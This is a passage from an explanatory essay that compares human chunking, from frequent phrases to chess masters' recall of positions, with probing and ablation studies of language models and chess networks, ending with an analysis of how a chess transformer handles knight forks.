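Every effect is in the expected direction. The frequency effect is hard to interpret on its own, because when two phrases are equally predictable, the more frequent one also contains a more frequent verb, and the frequency prediction is about phrases whose parts are equally common. But when a verb's total count stays the same, using it more often with "up" makes the phrase both more frequent and more predictable, and both changes lowered the score in all four models. So this experiment supports the frequency prediction, which the studies of split words never properly tested.

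The effects are small relative to the scores. For a phrase one standard deviation above average on both measures, OLMo-3's score is about 4.5, which still corresponds to a 99% probability that the token is "up". The word therefore remains detectable within the phrase, whereas information about individual tokens seems to be lost at the end of a split word.

A model could build both "give up" and "climb up" from their parts and still have different activations at "up", because the activation there also has to help predict the next word, and the likely next words after the two phrases differ. Houghton and colleagues are therefore too strict when they say that on a compositional account the representation of "up" should be the same in every context.

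Another possible explanation is that "up" functions differently in frequent phrases. In "give up", it is not a preposition and has little to do with direction. To address this, Houghton and colleagues trained a second probe to also recognise "up" inside words such as "cup" and "puppy". The frequency effect remained in all four models, but predictability had no effect in the smallest BabyLM and the opposite effect in the largest. This control is limited because neither probe was trained on "up" as it is used in "give up". If such uses are more common in frequent phrases, both probes would give those phrases lower scores even if the model stored no phrases whole.

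Houghton and colleagues also tested Whisper, a speech recognition model whose encoder processes the sound and whose decoder writes the text. In the decoder, "up" again looked less like the ordinary preposition in frequent and predictable phrases, even after they allowed for how long the speaker took to say it. The encoder's last layer did not show the frequency effect. If anything, "up" looked slightly more like the preposition in frequent phrases there. This weakens the parallel with human listening, since the encoder is the part that processes the sound. The decoder received the correct transcript as input, which makes it more like another text model.

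### Splitting a word into item, class and interaction

The probes in these experiments can't separate a unit for the whole phrase from the contributions of its parts. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, developed a method that can, but they applied it to single words in grammatical classes, not to phrases. For example, they asked whether "walk" as a verb is more than "walk" plus "verb".

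They averaged a model's activations over many uses of each word in each class, and split each average into four parts:

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall average, α is what the word i adds in any class, β is what the class c adds to any word, and γ is the interaction, whatever is left over for this word in this class. Suppose one number in the activation has these averages:

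| | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| "walk" | 3 | 9 |
| "run" | 1 | 3 |

The overall average is 4. "Walk" averages 6, so α is 2, and verbs also average 6, so β is 2. Adding these gives a predicted value of 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 9, so γ is 1. This method extends the interaction test from the first section to many words at once.

The six models were the three BabyLMs and three models from the Pythia family, with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Houghton and colleagues found 78 words that occurred at least ten times both as a noun and as a verb, and 49 nouns that occurred at least ten times both as a subject and as an object. At the last layer, the interaction's share of the combined word, class and interaction effects was:

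- 0.096 to 0.245 for part of speech (noun or verb)
- 0.045 to 0.094 for grammatical role (subject or object)

The word itself had the largest share, at least 0.65 in every model. These shares exclude the effect of the surrounding sentence, which accounted for more than half of the variation between activations. The interaction made up only 2% to 8% of the whole activation.

The interaction still contained information about how a word was being used. Houghton and colleagues removed the direction that distinguishes nouns from verbs in general, then trained a probe to tell a single word's noun uses from its verb uses. The probe was right 90% of the time in the largest BabyLM and 94% in the largest Pythia model. For subjects and objects, the figures were 80% and 84%. With shuffled labels, accuracy was close to chance (50%). The preceding text could explain some of these results, since nouns and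 verbs follow different words, but a linear prediction from the preceding activation explained only 8% to 21% of the interaction.

The result for grammatical role is probably the better evidence about regular combinations. Many English words change meaning between noun and verb. For example, the noun "play" can mean a theatre performance, while the verb usually means something else. A model has to represent that difference regardless of how it handles regular forms. A noun normally keeps its meaning whether it is a subject or an object, so the smaller interaction for grammatical role is closer to the kind of storage that usage-based theories predict.

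### Interactions that nobody planted

Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages in which they controlled every effect. In some of these languages, the word and the class each influenced what came next but did not interact. Networks with ReLUs, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero, still showed a reliable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the measure's false alarm rate of about 5%. Networks without ReLUs can't produce an interaction from such a language, because everything they compute is a sum.

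A ReLU can produce an interaction between the word and the class even though the network has stored nothing about this combination. Suppose a neuron receives 1 from the word and 1 from the class, and subtracts 1 before the ReLU. It outputs 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

Some of the apparently holistic structure in a network therefore comes from its architecture. In the widest of these small networks, the median interaction was 0.0056, and the smallest share in the language models was about eight times larger. This suggests that the language models also learned interactions from text. The comparison is rough, because the small networks had a single hidden layer and the language models had 12 or 24 layers, each with its own nonlinear steps. A fairer baseline would be a language model of the same size trained on text with no interactions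 to learn.

The small networks are also relevant to the capacity prediction, which says that networks with less capacity should form more units. As the hidden layer became wider, the interaction took up a larger share of the representation. Narrow networks had too few directions for a complicated interaction and lost part of it, so extra capacity made holistic structure easier to keep in these networks.

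Within each family of language models, width made little difference to the interaction share. For part of speech, the three BabyLMs had shares of about 0.10, 0.12 and 0.10 from narrowest to widest, while all three Pythia models were between 0.23 and 0.25. The Pythia models had trained on about a hundred times as many tokens. More experience with particular words would explain their higher shares, as usage-based theories would expect, but the two families also trained on different kinds of text.

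The ReLU result means that finding an interaction isn't enough to support the unity prediction, because almost any modern network could show one by accident. A convincing interaction would have to be larger than the architecture produces by itself, or grow with how often the parts occur together.

Researchers could check the second of these with the existing method, filling the same table with verbs as the rows and "up", "out" and "off" as the columns, and computing γ from the activations at the second word. If models store frequent phrases whole, γ should be larger for common pairs than for rare ones, after allowing for how common each word is. The architecture alone could not explain a positive result, though corpus statistics still could.

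## Expert memory in chess, and networks that play it

Studies of frequent phrases compare common material with rare material. Chess also allows a comparison between people who have seen a lot of the material and people who have seen little. Experimenters can also scramble the arrangement while keeping every piece on the board, which is why so much of the evidence on chunks comes from chess.

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot wanted to know why chess masters choose better moves than weaker players. He found that masters consider about as many moves and look about as far ahead, but remember positions better. After seeing an unfamiliar position of about 25 pieces for five seconds, masters could put 23 or 24 on the right squares. Players below master level did far worse.

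### Five seconds at the board

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the experiment with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. The main positions came from published games at about White's 21st move, with 24 to 26 pieces left. They made the scrambled positions by putting the pieces from such games on random squares. Players looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory.

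The table shows roughly how many pieces each player placed correctly on the first attempt. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) later estimated the figures for scrambled positions from the original graph.

| Player | Game positions | Scrambled positions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 2 | 14 |
| Strong amateur | 8 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
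| Beginner | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The master's memory is therefore not better in general. It is better for arrangements of the kind that occur in games.

This master did worse than de Groot's, probably because some of the positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine calmer positions, the three players recalled 81%, 49% and 33% of the pieces. The master recognised the actual game in four of these nine, but he did only slightly better on those (83% correct) than on the other five (79%). So the master's advantage doesn't come from remembering whole games.

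### Pauses as chunk boundaries

Chase and Simon also asked the players to copy a position that stayed in view, to find out where one chunk ended and the next began. They assumed that a player picks up one chunk per glance. Pieces placed after the same glance were seldom more than two seconds apart, while a new glance took about three seconds on average. In the memory task, which had no glances to count, they therefore treated any pause longer than two seconds as a boundary.

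Using pauses to identify chunks would be circular without independent evidence that the pieces placed between two pauses belong together. Chase and Simon therefore checked for five relations between pieces: attack, defence, adjacency, shared colour and shared type. If pauses mark real boundaries, two pieces placed in quick succession should have many of these relations, and two pieces separated by a pause should have about as many as a random pair on the board.

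| Relation between two successive pieces | Any two pieces | Placed within 2 seconds | Placed after a longer pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 3% | 26% |
| Defence, adjacency, colour and type (mostly pawn chains) | 1.6% | 18% | 2.6% |

The pauses pass this test well. Across all the combinations of relations, the correlation with the frequencies for arbitrary pairs was 0.87 after long pauses and about zero after short ones. Few methods for finding units in a network have been checked against evidence this independent of the method.

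The master's chunks were also highly stereotyped. Of 77 chunks, 60 were pawn chains, castled kings with their surroundings, or clusters of pieces of one colour.

If short-term memory holds a fixed number of chunks, skill should change only their size. The master's first chunks were larger (3.8 pieces, against 2.6 and 2.4 for the two weaker players), but the master also recalled more chunks per position, 7.7 against 5.7 and 5.3. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organise chunks into larger structures, or might work out some placements from general knowledge. The second possibility is serious because de Groot had pointed out that a player can get 44% of the pieces right just by setting up a typical position.

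The 1973 study had only three players, but its basic method has held up. *Expert Chess Memory*, a later replication with different equipment, again supported the two-second boundary, although its masters used much larger chunks than the 1973 master did.

### The 50,000 chunks

The figure of 50,000 chunks that popular accounts often give for a chess master is an estimate, since nobody has counted them. In 1973 Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program that learned patterns of pieces and used them to recall positions. From its performance, they estimated that a master needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. In *Chunks*, Gobet describes the usual figure as the product of computer simulations and mathematical extrapolation.

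The estimate of how many chunks a chess master knows depends on what counts as a separate chunk. If a pawn chain shifted one file to the left counts as a new chunk, the estimate is much higher. Recall gets worse when experimenters show positions in mirror image, which suggests that chunks are tied to particular squares, but the estimate still spans a factor of ten. It would be a mistake to use it to choose the dictionary size of a sparse autoencoder for a chess network.

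### The small advantage on scrambled boards

Gobet and Simon collected 13 experiments and found that chess experts keep a small advantage on scrambled boards, although textbooks long reported that they lose it entirely. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of the experiments, which would happen by chance less than twice in a thousand times. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment.

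Stronger chess players have only a small advantage in recalling scrambled boards. A player with an Elo rating 400 points above an opponent's should score about ten times as many game points. For each additional 400 rating points, players recalled roughly one more piece from scrambled boards and five more from game positions. Most of the experiments had too few players to detect a difference of one piece.

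Gobet and Simon offered three explanations for why stronger players recall scrambled boards better. Someone who knows many chunks will sometimes find one on a scrambled board by chance, strong players may have strategies for unusual positions, and they may know the geometry of the board better. Their simulations supported the first explanation, because a program that had learned more chunks from real games also recalled more of the scrambled boards. They found no sign that strong players guess more. After a five-second view, masters wrongly placed 1.0 pieces on average, while the two weaker groups wrongly placed 3.1 and 3.4.

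The strict familiarity prediction, that expertise gives no advantage on scrambled material, is therefore false for people. It shouldn't be the standard for networks either, because a unit that occasionally responds to scrambled boards could still represent a chunk that appears on those boards by chance.

### Templates and constraints

The original chunking theory also had trouble explaining how quickly masters store a position in long-term memory, and how their chunks relate to their plans. Gobet and Simon developed *template theory* to deal with both problems. In this theory, a chunk that a player uses often grows into a template. A template has a fixed core, much like a chunk, and slots for details that vary, such as which piece stands on a certain square.

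*The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory* (Gobet and Waters) describes how this works in the computer model CHREST. The model sorts visual input through a branching series of tests until it reaches a stored pattern, and it can keep three patterns in visual short-term memory. Filling a slot in a template takes a quarter of a second, while adding a piece to an ordinary chunk takes two seconds and creating a new chunk takes longer than the five seconds for which the position is shown. A template typically stores about ten pieces, so three templates could cover a 25-piece position, whereas three four-piece chunks would cover only 12 pieces.

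Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang proposed a very different account in 1998, the *constraint attunement hypothesis*. It predicts that experts have an advantage to the extent that the material has constraints relevant to the goal of the game and the experts attend to those constraints, but it doesn't describe how memory stores the material. For example, a player who sees that White is preparing an attack on one side of the board can rule out many arrangements of the white pieces, and has less left to remember. Fully random material has no constraints, so experts should have no advantage on it.

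Vicente and Wang argued that the constraint account could still explain masters' small advantage on scrambled boards. Scrambling moves the pieces to random squares but keeps the same set of pieces, and a master knows what set to expect after 20 moves. They proposed choosing the pieces at random as well. Gobet and Waters did so, producing boards with three black knights, or with no king or more than one on a side, and showed them to 36 players. Stronger players still recalled more, as template theory predicted and the constraint account did not.

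This is good evidence that stored patterns contribute to expert recall, but it doesn't show that they fully explain it. Lane and Chang, in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, found that chess knowledge helps predict recall even among players with similar experience. They take this as evidence that recall depends on conceptual knowledge as well as familiar patterns, though players with equal experience may also have learned different numbers of patterns.

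The dispute matters for networks because the constraint account closely resembles the corpus-statistics explanation from the first section. Psychologists could distinguish the constraint account from template theory only by using boards with no useful regularities left.

### The prediction for a network

How well a probe can read out a *configuration*, such as a castled king behind its pawns, is a better counterpart of human recall than whether a chess network's activations contain the position of each piece. The network receives the whole board as input and doesn't have to remember it, so its early layers will usually contain those positions on any board, and testing for them is uninformative.

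If the network has units for familiar configurations, the probe should do better on boards like those in training than on scrambled ones, and this difference should be larger in stronger networks:

(strong, familiar − strong, scrambled) > (weak, familiar − weak, scrambled)

In the human data, the left side is 14 pieces for the master and the right side is 1 for the beginner.

The test needs to compare game positions with scrambled boards, and strong networks with weak ones. A stronger network may represent everything more clearly, including scrambled boards. A probe trained on game positions will also probably do worse on any unusual board, even if the network represents both kinds equally well. Comparing the drop in probe performance between strong and weak networks partly corrects for this effect of training, since both probes are trained and tested on the same kinds of boards.

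### Probing for chess concepts

The best-known early study is *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021). AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so any human concept in it must have come from the game itself. McGrath and colleagues took their concepts mostly from the evaluation functions of conventional chess programs. The concepts ranged from whether there is a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) to mobility and an evaluation of the whole position. For each concept, the researchers trained sparse linear probes at many layers of the network and many stages of AlphaZero's training.

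Probes could predict many of the concepts more accurately from AlphaZero's activations than from its input, so the network was computing something relevant to them. Many concepts appeared at about the same point early in training, when the network's choice of moves was also changing fast. At first, its evaluations depended mainly on how many pieces each side had, and king safety and mobility became important much later. A second training run gave very similar results.

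As AlphaZero became stronger, these concepts became easier to detect with probes, which fits the part of the prediction about skill. McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes can show only correlation. The comparison also doesn't separate familiar boards from unfamiliar ones.

*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* matches the human experiments more closely, because it applies the same methods to networks trained to imitate players at different skill levels. Many concepts were easier to decode from networks that imitated stronger players. Simple concepts were clearest in early layers, while complex ones emerged later.

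Chunking research roughly predicts this result, but so does almost any other theory. If strong players pay attention to king safety, a network has to represent king safety to predict their moves. The result would be evidence about chunks if the stronger networks' advantage shrank on scrambled boards, but the reported findings cover only skill and depth.

Another problem is that most of the concepts are categories, in the sense of the first section, rather than chunks. "White controls the centre" describes a large class of positions that may have no arrangement of pieces in common, whereas a master's chunk is a particular group of pieces on particular squares.

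### A grandmaster-level network on Chess960

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested a transformer with 270 million parameters on less familiar boards. It plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead, but it plays much worse at Chess960, a variant in which the pieces on each side's back row start in a random order.

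They took six strategic concepts from an existing set of test positions and had players rated above 2200 label 240 new positions from Chess960 games, 40 for each concept. They then trained three types of probe on standard positions and tested them on both standard and Chess960 positions. Two of the probes were linear and read the activation at only the token for the network's chosen move. The third was a small network that read all 79 tokens.

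The table gives the fall in accuracy from standard chess to Chess960, in percentage points.

| Concept | Sparse linear probe | Logistic regression | All-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 11.2 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 11.1 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| Open files and diagonals | 7.1 | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawn | 8.8 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Advancing the a, b or c pawn | 6.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
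| Centre control | 4.3 | 1.5 | 5.3 |

Lomasov and colleagues report a drop of 10–20% in their abstract, but only four of the 18 drops in their results reach 10 points, and the average is 7.6. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding, but drops of this size are weak evidence for that. Different people also supplied the two sets of positions and may have applied the labels slightly differently.

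Knight outposts showed the largest average fall. An outpost is a knight on an advanced square where a pawn protects it and enemy pawns can't easily chase it away, so of the six concepts it is the most like a configuration. Centre control, which is among the least like one, showed the smallest fall. This fits the familiarity prediction, but six concepts are too few to be strong evidence, and the fall for pawn play in the centre was almost as large as for knight outposts.

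Chess960 is a poor substitute for a scrambled board. The pawns start on their usual squares, the rules are the same apart from some details of castling, and strong players make sensible moves for much of the game. They still build pawn chains and castle their kings, producing the configurations that made up most of the master's chunks in 1973. The random start mainly removes memorised openings. Chunking theory would therefore predict a modest fall on Chess960 and a large one on scrambled boards, but the study tested only Chess960. It also used a single network, so it can't compare levels of skill.

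### Concepts that fade in the late layers

Lomasov and colleagues also report that the concepts become harder to read deeper in the network. Accuracy was about 70–85% in layers 2 to 5 and 50–65% by layer 15 of 18, with chance at 50%. They interpret this as a drift from human concepts towards "alien" representations.

One of several more ordinary explanations is that the early accuracy partly reflects the move itself. "Advancing the f, g or h pawn" describes a kind of move, and the linear probes read the token for the move the network has chosen. If that move pushes the g-pawn, the token's identity already gives the answer in an early layer, much as the early layers of a language model contain the identity of a word. This information would naturally fade as later layers process it.

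The concept may also have moved to other tokens, which the linear probes don't use. The third probe uses all the tokens, but it first combines them with one fixed set of weights, so it would have trouble detecting an outpost, which can appear on many squares.

The network may also have finished using the concept. In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar studied a smaller chess transformer and converted the activations at each of its 12 layers directly into predicted moves. By layer 9, these predictions were already very similar to the final ones (median cosine similarity 0.92). A late layer that mostly encodes the next move needs little information about the concepts used to choose it.

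Finally, the analyst's list of concepts may be too simple for the late layers. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders on a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Simple rules about the game matched 35.8% of the features almost perfectly in the first layer, but only 6.8% in the last. About 13–20% of features lacked a good match because Zhang's hand-written descriptions of the board did not include a suitable one. The complex chess concepts that emerge late in the imitation networks also suggest that such lists may be too simple.

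To find out whether the 270-million-parameter network still depends on a concept, researchers would have to remove the concept's direction in an early layer and see whether the chosen move changes, because a probe's failure at layer 15 isn't enough to tell.

### Language models on familiar and random boards

The nearest thing to the original scrambled-board experiment looks at the moves of language models and not at their activations. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked general-purpose models for the best move in 1,500 positions:

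- 500 familiar positions, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of master games
- 500 novel positions, which they reached by playing ten random legal moves for each side
- 500 random positions, with both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares

The table shows how often the models suggested an illegal move, in percent. Gemini and Claude used a different notation for moves, so small differences between the model families mean little.

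| Model | Familiar | Novel | Random | Random minus familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0 | 0 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 | 51.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |

The first three rows look much like the human data. The weakest model does poorly on every kind of board, and stronger models improve most on familiar boards, so the values in the last column grow. Move quality follows the same pattern. With little reasoning, the legal moves that the GPT models suggested on random boards were no better on average than legal moves picked at random.

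With more reasoning, however, GPT-5 closed most of the gap in legality. It can apparently work out the rules on a strange board if it reasons for longer, using about five times as many tokens as on a familiar one. Chess masters don't have time to do this in a five-second recall test, so this result has no counterpart in Chase and Simon's experiment.

Part of the gap comes from checks rather than familiarity. The player to move is in check in 54% of the random positions and 0.4% of the familiar ones, and being in check makes most moves illegal. These positions accounted for 57–97% of the illegal moves on random boards, depending on the model. The gap is smaller without them, but it remains. GPT-4o's illegal-move rate, for example, still rose from 32.7% on novel boards to 51.7% on random ones. Claude's figure also includes 200 answers that hit a length limit, and it falls to 54.3% without them.

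Pleiss and colleagues mention that tokenization, itself a kind of chunking, could also have caused the failure. The models received each board as a line of text, and the tokenizer may have split the text for random boards into more and stranger pieces before the network processed it.

They did not test human players on the same positions. They argue that people would slow down on random boards but still follow the rules, which seems likely for experienced players. If so, the models' failures are worse than any that chunking research predicts, because a master shown unfamiliar configurations remembers fewer pieces but still knows how each piece moves.

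The performance of small specialised models also depends heavily on their training data. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained a 25-million-parameter model on pairs of positions and best moves. The version trained on puzzles made legal moves in 98.5% of new puzzle positions and found a correct move in 81.7%. The corresponding figures for a version trained on ordinary games between chess engines were 28.3% and 2.2%. Tang attributes the difference in legal moves mainly to the kind of positions in training. But the puzzle version was trained on 13.3 million positions and the other on about 55,000, so the amount of training data could explain much of it.

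### The Chase and Simon design on activations

None of these studies applies the full Chase and Simon design, with game positions, scrambled positions and several levels of skill, to a network's activations, though someone may have done so elsewhere. Davis and Sukthankar took their inspiration from the human experiments, but they examined which earlier moves each attention head attends to, averaged over 1,000 games, and did not look for groups of pieces.

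Researchers could run the experiment without much difficulty by taking networks that imitate players of different strength and applying the interaction test from the first section to pairs of pieces. They could use Chase and Simon's five relations to predict that pairs sharing many relations should interact more than pairs sharing none.

That result alone would prove little, because defending a piece affects that piece's value under the rules of chess, whether or not anyone has seen the pair before. A more informative test would compare pairs with the same relations on game boards and on scrambled boards, in strong and weak networks, while accounting for how often each pair occurs in the training games. Litman's test of knight forks in the chess network Maia-3 covers one part of this design by comparing a configuration with its parts.

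## Is a knight fork one unit or the sum of two?

A knight moves in an L shape, two squares in one direction and one to the side, and it can jump over other pieces. In a *fork*, one piece attacks two enemy pieces at once. If a knight forks the king and queen, neither can capture it, because neither can move in an L shape. The opponent must answer the attack on the king (a *check*) immediately, and the knight then takes the queen.

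The two attacks in a fork are much stronger together than apart. The opponent can often answer a check alone by just moving the king, and can usually move an attacked queen away. A fork is therefore a good test of the unity prediction, since it has two clear parts and an experimenter can remove either one from the board.

### Why chunking theory expects a unit

Litman, a chess player who studied knight forks in the chess network Maia-3, reports that a fork "just pops into my conscious awareness" without his thinking of two separate attacks. He distrusts this kind of introspection, but experiments give his report some support. Kiesel, Kunde and colleagues (2009) describe a study by Reingold and others in which players saw part of a board and judged whether one marked piece was giving check. Skilled players had trouble ignoring a second piece that was giving check, which suggests that they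 notice such attacks automatically.

Strong players also find the important part of a board quickly. In *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information*, Sheridan and Reingold (2014) made pairs of chess problems that differed only in whether one piece was a bishop or a knight. Changing that piece put the best move in a different part of the board. Experts looked more at the relevant region within their first five eye fixations, while novices did so only later.

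According to chunking theory, this happens because experts store familiar configurations together with the moves they suggest. Forks come up often and decide games, so by this account players should store them. But these experiments don't show that people treat a fork as more than two attacks. Reingold and Sheridan (2023), in *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing*, recorded eye movements while players looked for double checks, in which two pieces attack the king at once. A similar task could compare forks with each of their two attacks alone.

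Strictly, chunking theory predicts many units for knight forks, one for each common arrangement of the pieces. Knight forks come in thousands of arrangements, so a single unit for all of them would be closer to a category than to the chunks Chase and Simon described in a chess master.

Litman expected a single unit for a different reason, based on the superposition hypothesis. Forks of king and queen are rare but very valuable, so a network would benefit from giving such a pattern its own direction.

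### Reading a move's score layer by layer

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained Maia-3 to predict the moves people play in fast online games. The largest of its three versions predicts 57.1% of these moves correctly. Each of the 64 squares is a token, so an attention head can carry information directly from the king's square to the knight's. The network also receives both players' ratings, so the same weights can imitate a beginner or a master.

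Litman used the smallest version, which has 5 million parameters and eight layers numbered 0 to 7, and set it to imitate players rated 2700. The 500 test positions came from online games in which someone had played a safe knight fork of king and queen. After each step of the computation, Litman calculated the forking move's score (its logit) by treating the intermediate activations as if they were the final ones, a method called the *logit lens*. Litman recorded where the score first passed 2.5, a threshold that Litman admits is somewhat arbitrary.

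Litman then edited the boards but kept the knight's move the same. Deleting the queen left only the check, and moving the king to a safe square left only the attack on the queen.

| What the knight's move does | Score first passes 2.5 after the attention step of layer 5 |
|---|---|
| Attacks king and queen | about 92% |
| Gives check only | about 70% |
| Attacks the queen only | about 32% |
| Neither | about 6% |

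The figure was about 18% for the network's second-best move in the original positions, so layer 5 isn't simply where good moves become readable. The check-only move was still the network's favourite in 172 of the 500 positions, yet it crossed the threshold at this step about twice as often as that. At this stage, Litman interpreted layer 5 as dealing with *forcing* moves, which demand an immediate reply.

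These percentages can't show whether the fork is a unit, because when a score crosses a fixed threshold depends on how high it rises as well as when it rises. A move that ends with a low score may cross the threshold later than a move that ends with a high one, or never, even if the network processes both at the same layer. The edits also change more than the fork. Deleting a queen greatly changes the balance of the game, and in one of Litman's examples the knight's move is checkmate whether or not the queen is there.

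### The interaction in the scores

Litman therefore applied the interaction formula from the first section to the scores themselves. The result stayed near zero through most of the network, then rose to about 1.5 logits at the end. Litman concluded that the network mostly builds forks from their parts.

The zeros in the early layers are weak evidence for this. If the network hasn't yet computed any of the four moves, all four scores are low, so the interaction is close to zero whatever happens in later layers. Only layers from about 5 onwards are informative.

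The rise at the end also matters more than its size suggests. The final layer's scores determine the move, while the earlier readings only estimate what the network would do if it stopped there. An extra 1.5 logits multiplies the odds of the fork against any other move by about 4.5. The fork therefore seems to exceed the sum of its parts in the network's final output, although Litman isn't sure whether the rise is meaningful.

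The choice of positions could have produced some of this rise. Litman selected positions where a person had played the fork, and the network probably gives the fork an unusually high score in those positions. The edited boards were not selected this way. This difference would push the interaction upwards, which makes the near-zero readings more believable and the final 1.5 less so.

Adding logits multiplies odds, so the network can give forks much higher odds without a separate unit for them, even if the interaction in logits is zero.

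It is also unclear how far to trust readings from the middle of a network. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) applied the logit lens to Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, and found that the readings do not settle smoothly on the final output the way they typically do in language models. A sudden jump at one layer may partly reflect when the logit lens becomes able to read the activations.

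### From fork detector to knight auditor

The scores show when a fork becomes readable but not which part of the network is responsible. Litman removed the attention heads of layer 5 one at a time in 100 fork positions. Without head 5, the fork was no longer the network's top move in 62 positions. Removing any other head in the layer had this effect in at most 11. Head 5's attention pattern is also shaped almost exactly like a knight's move.

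Head 5 isn't a general fork detector. The earlier experiment, which made it look like one, tested only knight moves. In the follow-up, *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (August 2026), Litman tested 250 positions in which a pawn forked the king and queen. Removing head 5 changed the score of these forks by only +0.10 on average, compared with about −2.8 for knight forks.

Litman also looked at other knight moves, including "hollow" attacks, which threaten nothing because the target is well defended or worth too little. The table shows the average change in a move's score when Litman removed the head. A positive number means the head normally lowers the move's score.

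| Knight move | Change without head 5 |
|---|---|
| Fork of king and queen | about −2.8 |
| Hollow attack on a pawn | −0.11 |
| Hollow attack on a bishop | −0.01 |
| Hollow attack on a rook | +0.13 |
| Hollow attack on a queen | +0.56 |
| Bad move that attacks something | +0.27 |
| Bad move that attacks nothing | +0.78 |

Litman now calls the head a "knight move auditor", which supports knight moves that make real threats and suppresses pointless ones. But Litman counted a move as good if it was the network's own top choice, and as bad if the network ranked it tenth or lower and gave it a probability of at most 2%. Under this definition, almost any head that affects knight moves would seem to support good ones and suppress bad ones, because the head itself helped determine the ranking. The results for hollow attacks are less affected by this problem, since Litman defined hollow attacks by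 what the knight attacks.

The revision removes the best candidate for a fork unit. Knight forks depend heavily on head 5, but so would any strong knight move if the head evaluates knight moves.

### Forks move deeper as skill rises

In September 2026 Litman published a study of the 23-million-parameter version that seems to point the other way. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, kept the weights fixed and raised the skill setting from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100. At each setting, Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and recorded how much the score of a given move changed. The *causal centre of mass* is the average layer of the heads, weighted by the size of these changes:

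centre of mass = sum of (layer × size of change) / sum of (size of change)

If removing a head in layer 2 changes the score by 3, removing one in layer 6 changes it by 1, and removing any other head has no effect, the centre is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1)/4 = 3.

As the skill setting rose, the centre for knight forks moved 0.86 layers deeper, compared with 0.40 for the check alone and 0.34 for the attack on the queen alone. The shift for forks is larger than the other two combined (0.74), which Litman notes is consistent with a fork feature that is more than the sum of its parts.

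This comparison omits the baseline. Every kind of move that Litman measured shifted deeper, including blunders and quiet moves, so adding the two parts together counts this general shift twice. The network's best move other than the fork gives a rough baseline:

| Forking piece | Fork | Check only | Queen only | Best other move | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
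| Bishop | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Rook | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

With the baseline included, the interaction is positive for all three pieces and largest for the knight. This is stronger evidence for a non-additive shift than Litman's own comparison, though the baseline moves come from a slightly different set of positions. A knight attack on two pieces other than the king and queen also shifted by 0.56, more than either half of the fork. Perhaps the later layers do extra computation whenever a knight attacks two pieces. The unit would then be more general than a fork of king and queen.

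The heads that became more important are suggestive too. The effect of two heads, in layers 5 and 7, on knight forks grew four to eight times, and they accounted for 30% of the total at the highest setting. The layer 5 head seems to attend most from a valuable piece's square to squares where a knight could fork it. But head 5 in the smaller network also seemed to detect forks until Litman tested it on pawn forks.

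The direction of the shift doesn't fit easily with chunking theory, which might lead one to expect forks to need fewer layers at high skill because experts recognise stored patterns at once. Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, suggested to Litman that a skilled network should compute such features early so that later layers can reuse them. However, the network uses the same weights at every skill setting. At 700 it is predicting the moves of people who often miss forks, so comparing settings isn't the same as comparing an expert's memory with a beginner's.

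### How both measurements could be right

The scores and the centre of mass measure different things, and one can be additive when the other isn't. In an imaginary network with two heads, only the head in layer 2 is active at low skill. It adds 2 to the score of every knight move, so the centre is always at layer 2. At high skill, the head in layer 6 also becomes active. It subtracts 1 from the score of every knight move, but adds 1.5 for a check and 1.5 for an attack on the queen.

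| Move at high skill | Layer 2 head | Layer 6 head | Score | Shift of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Check only | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Queen only | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Neither | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1.3 |

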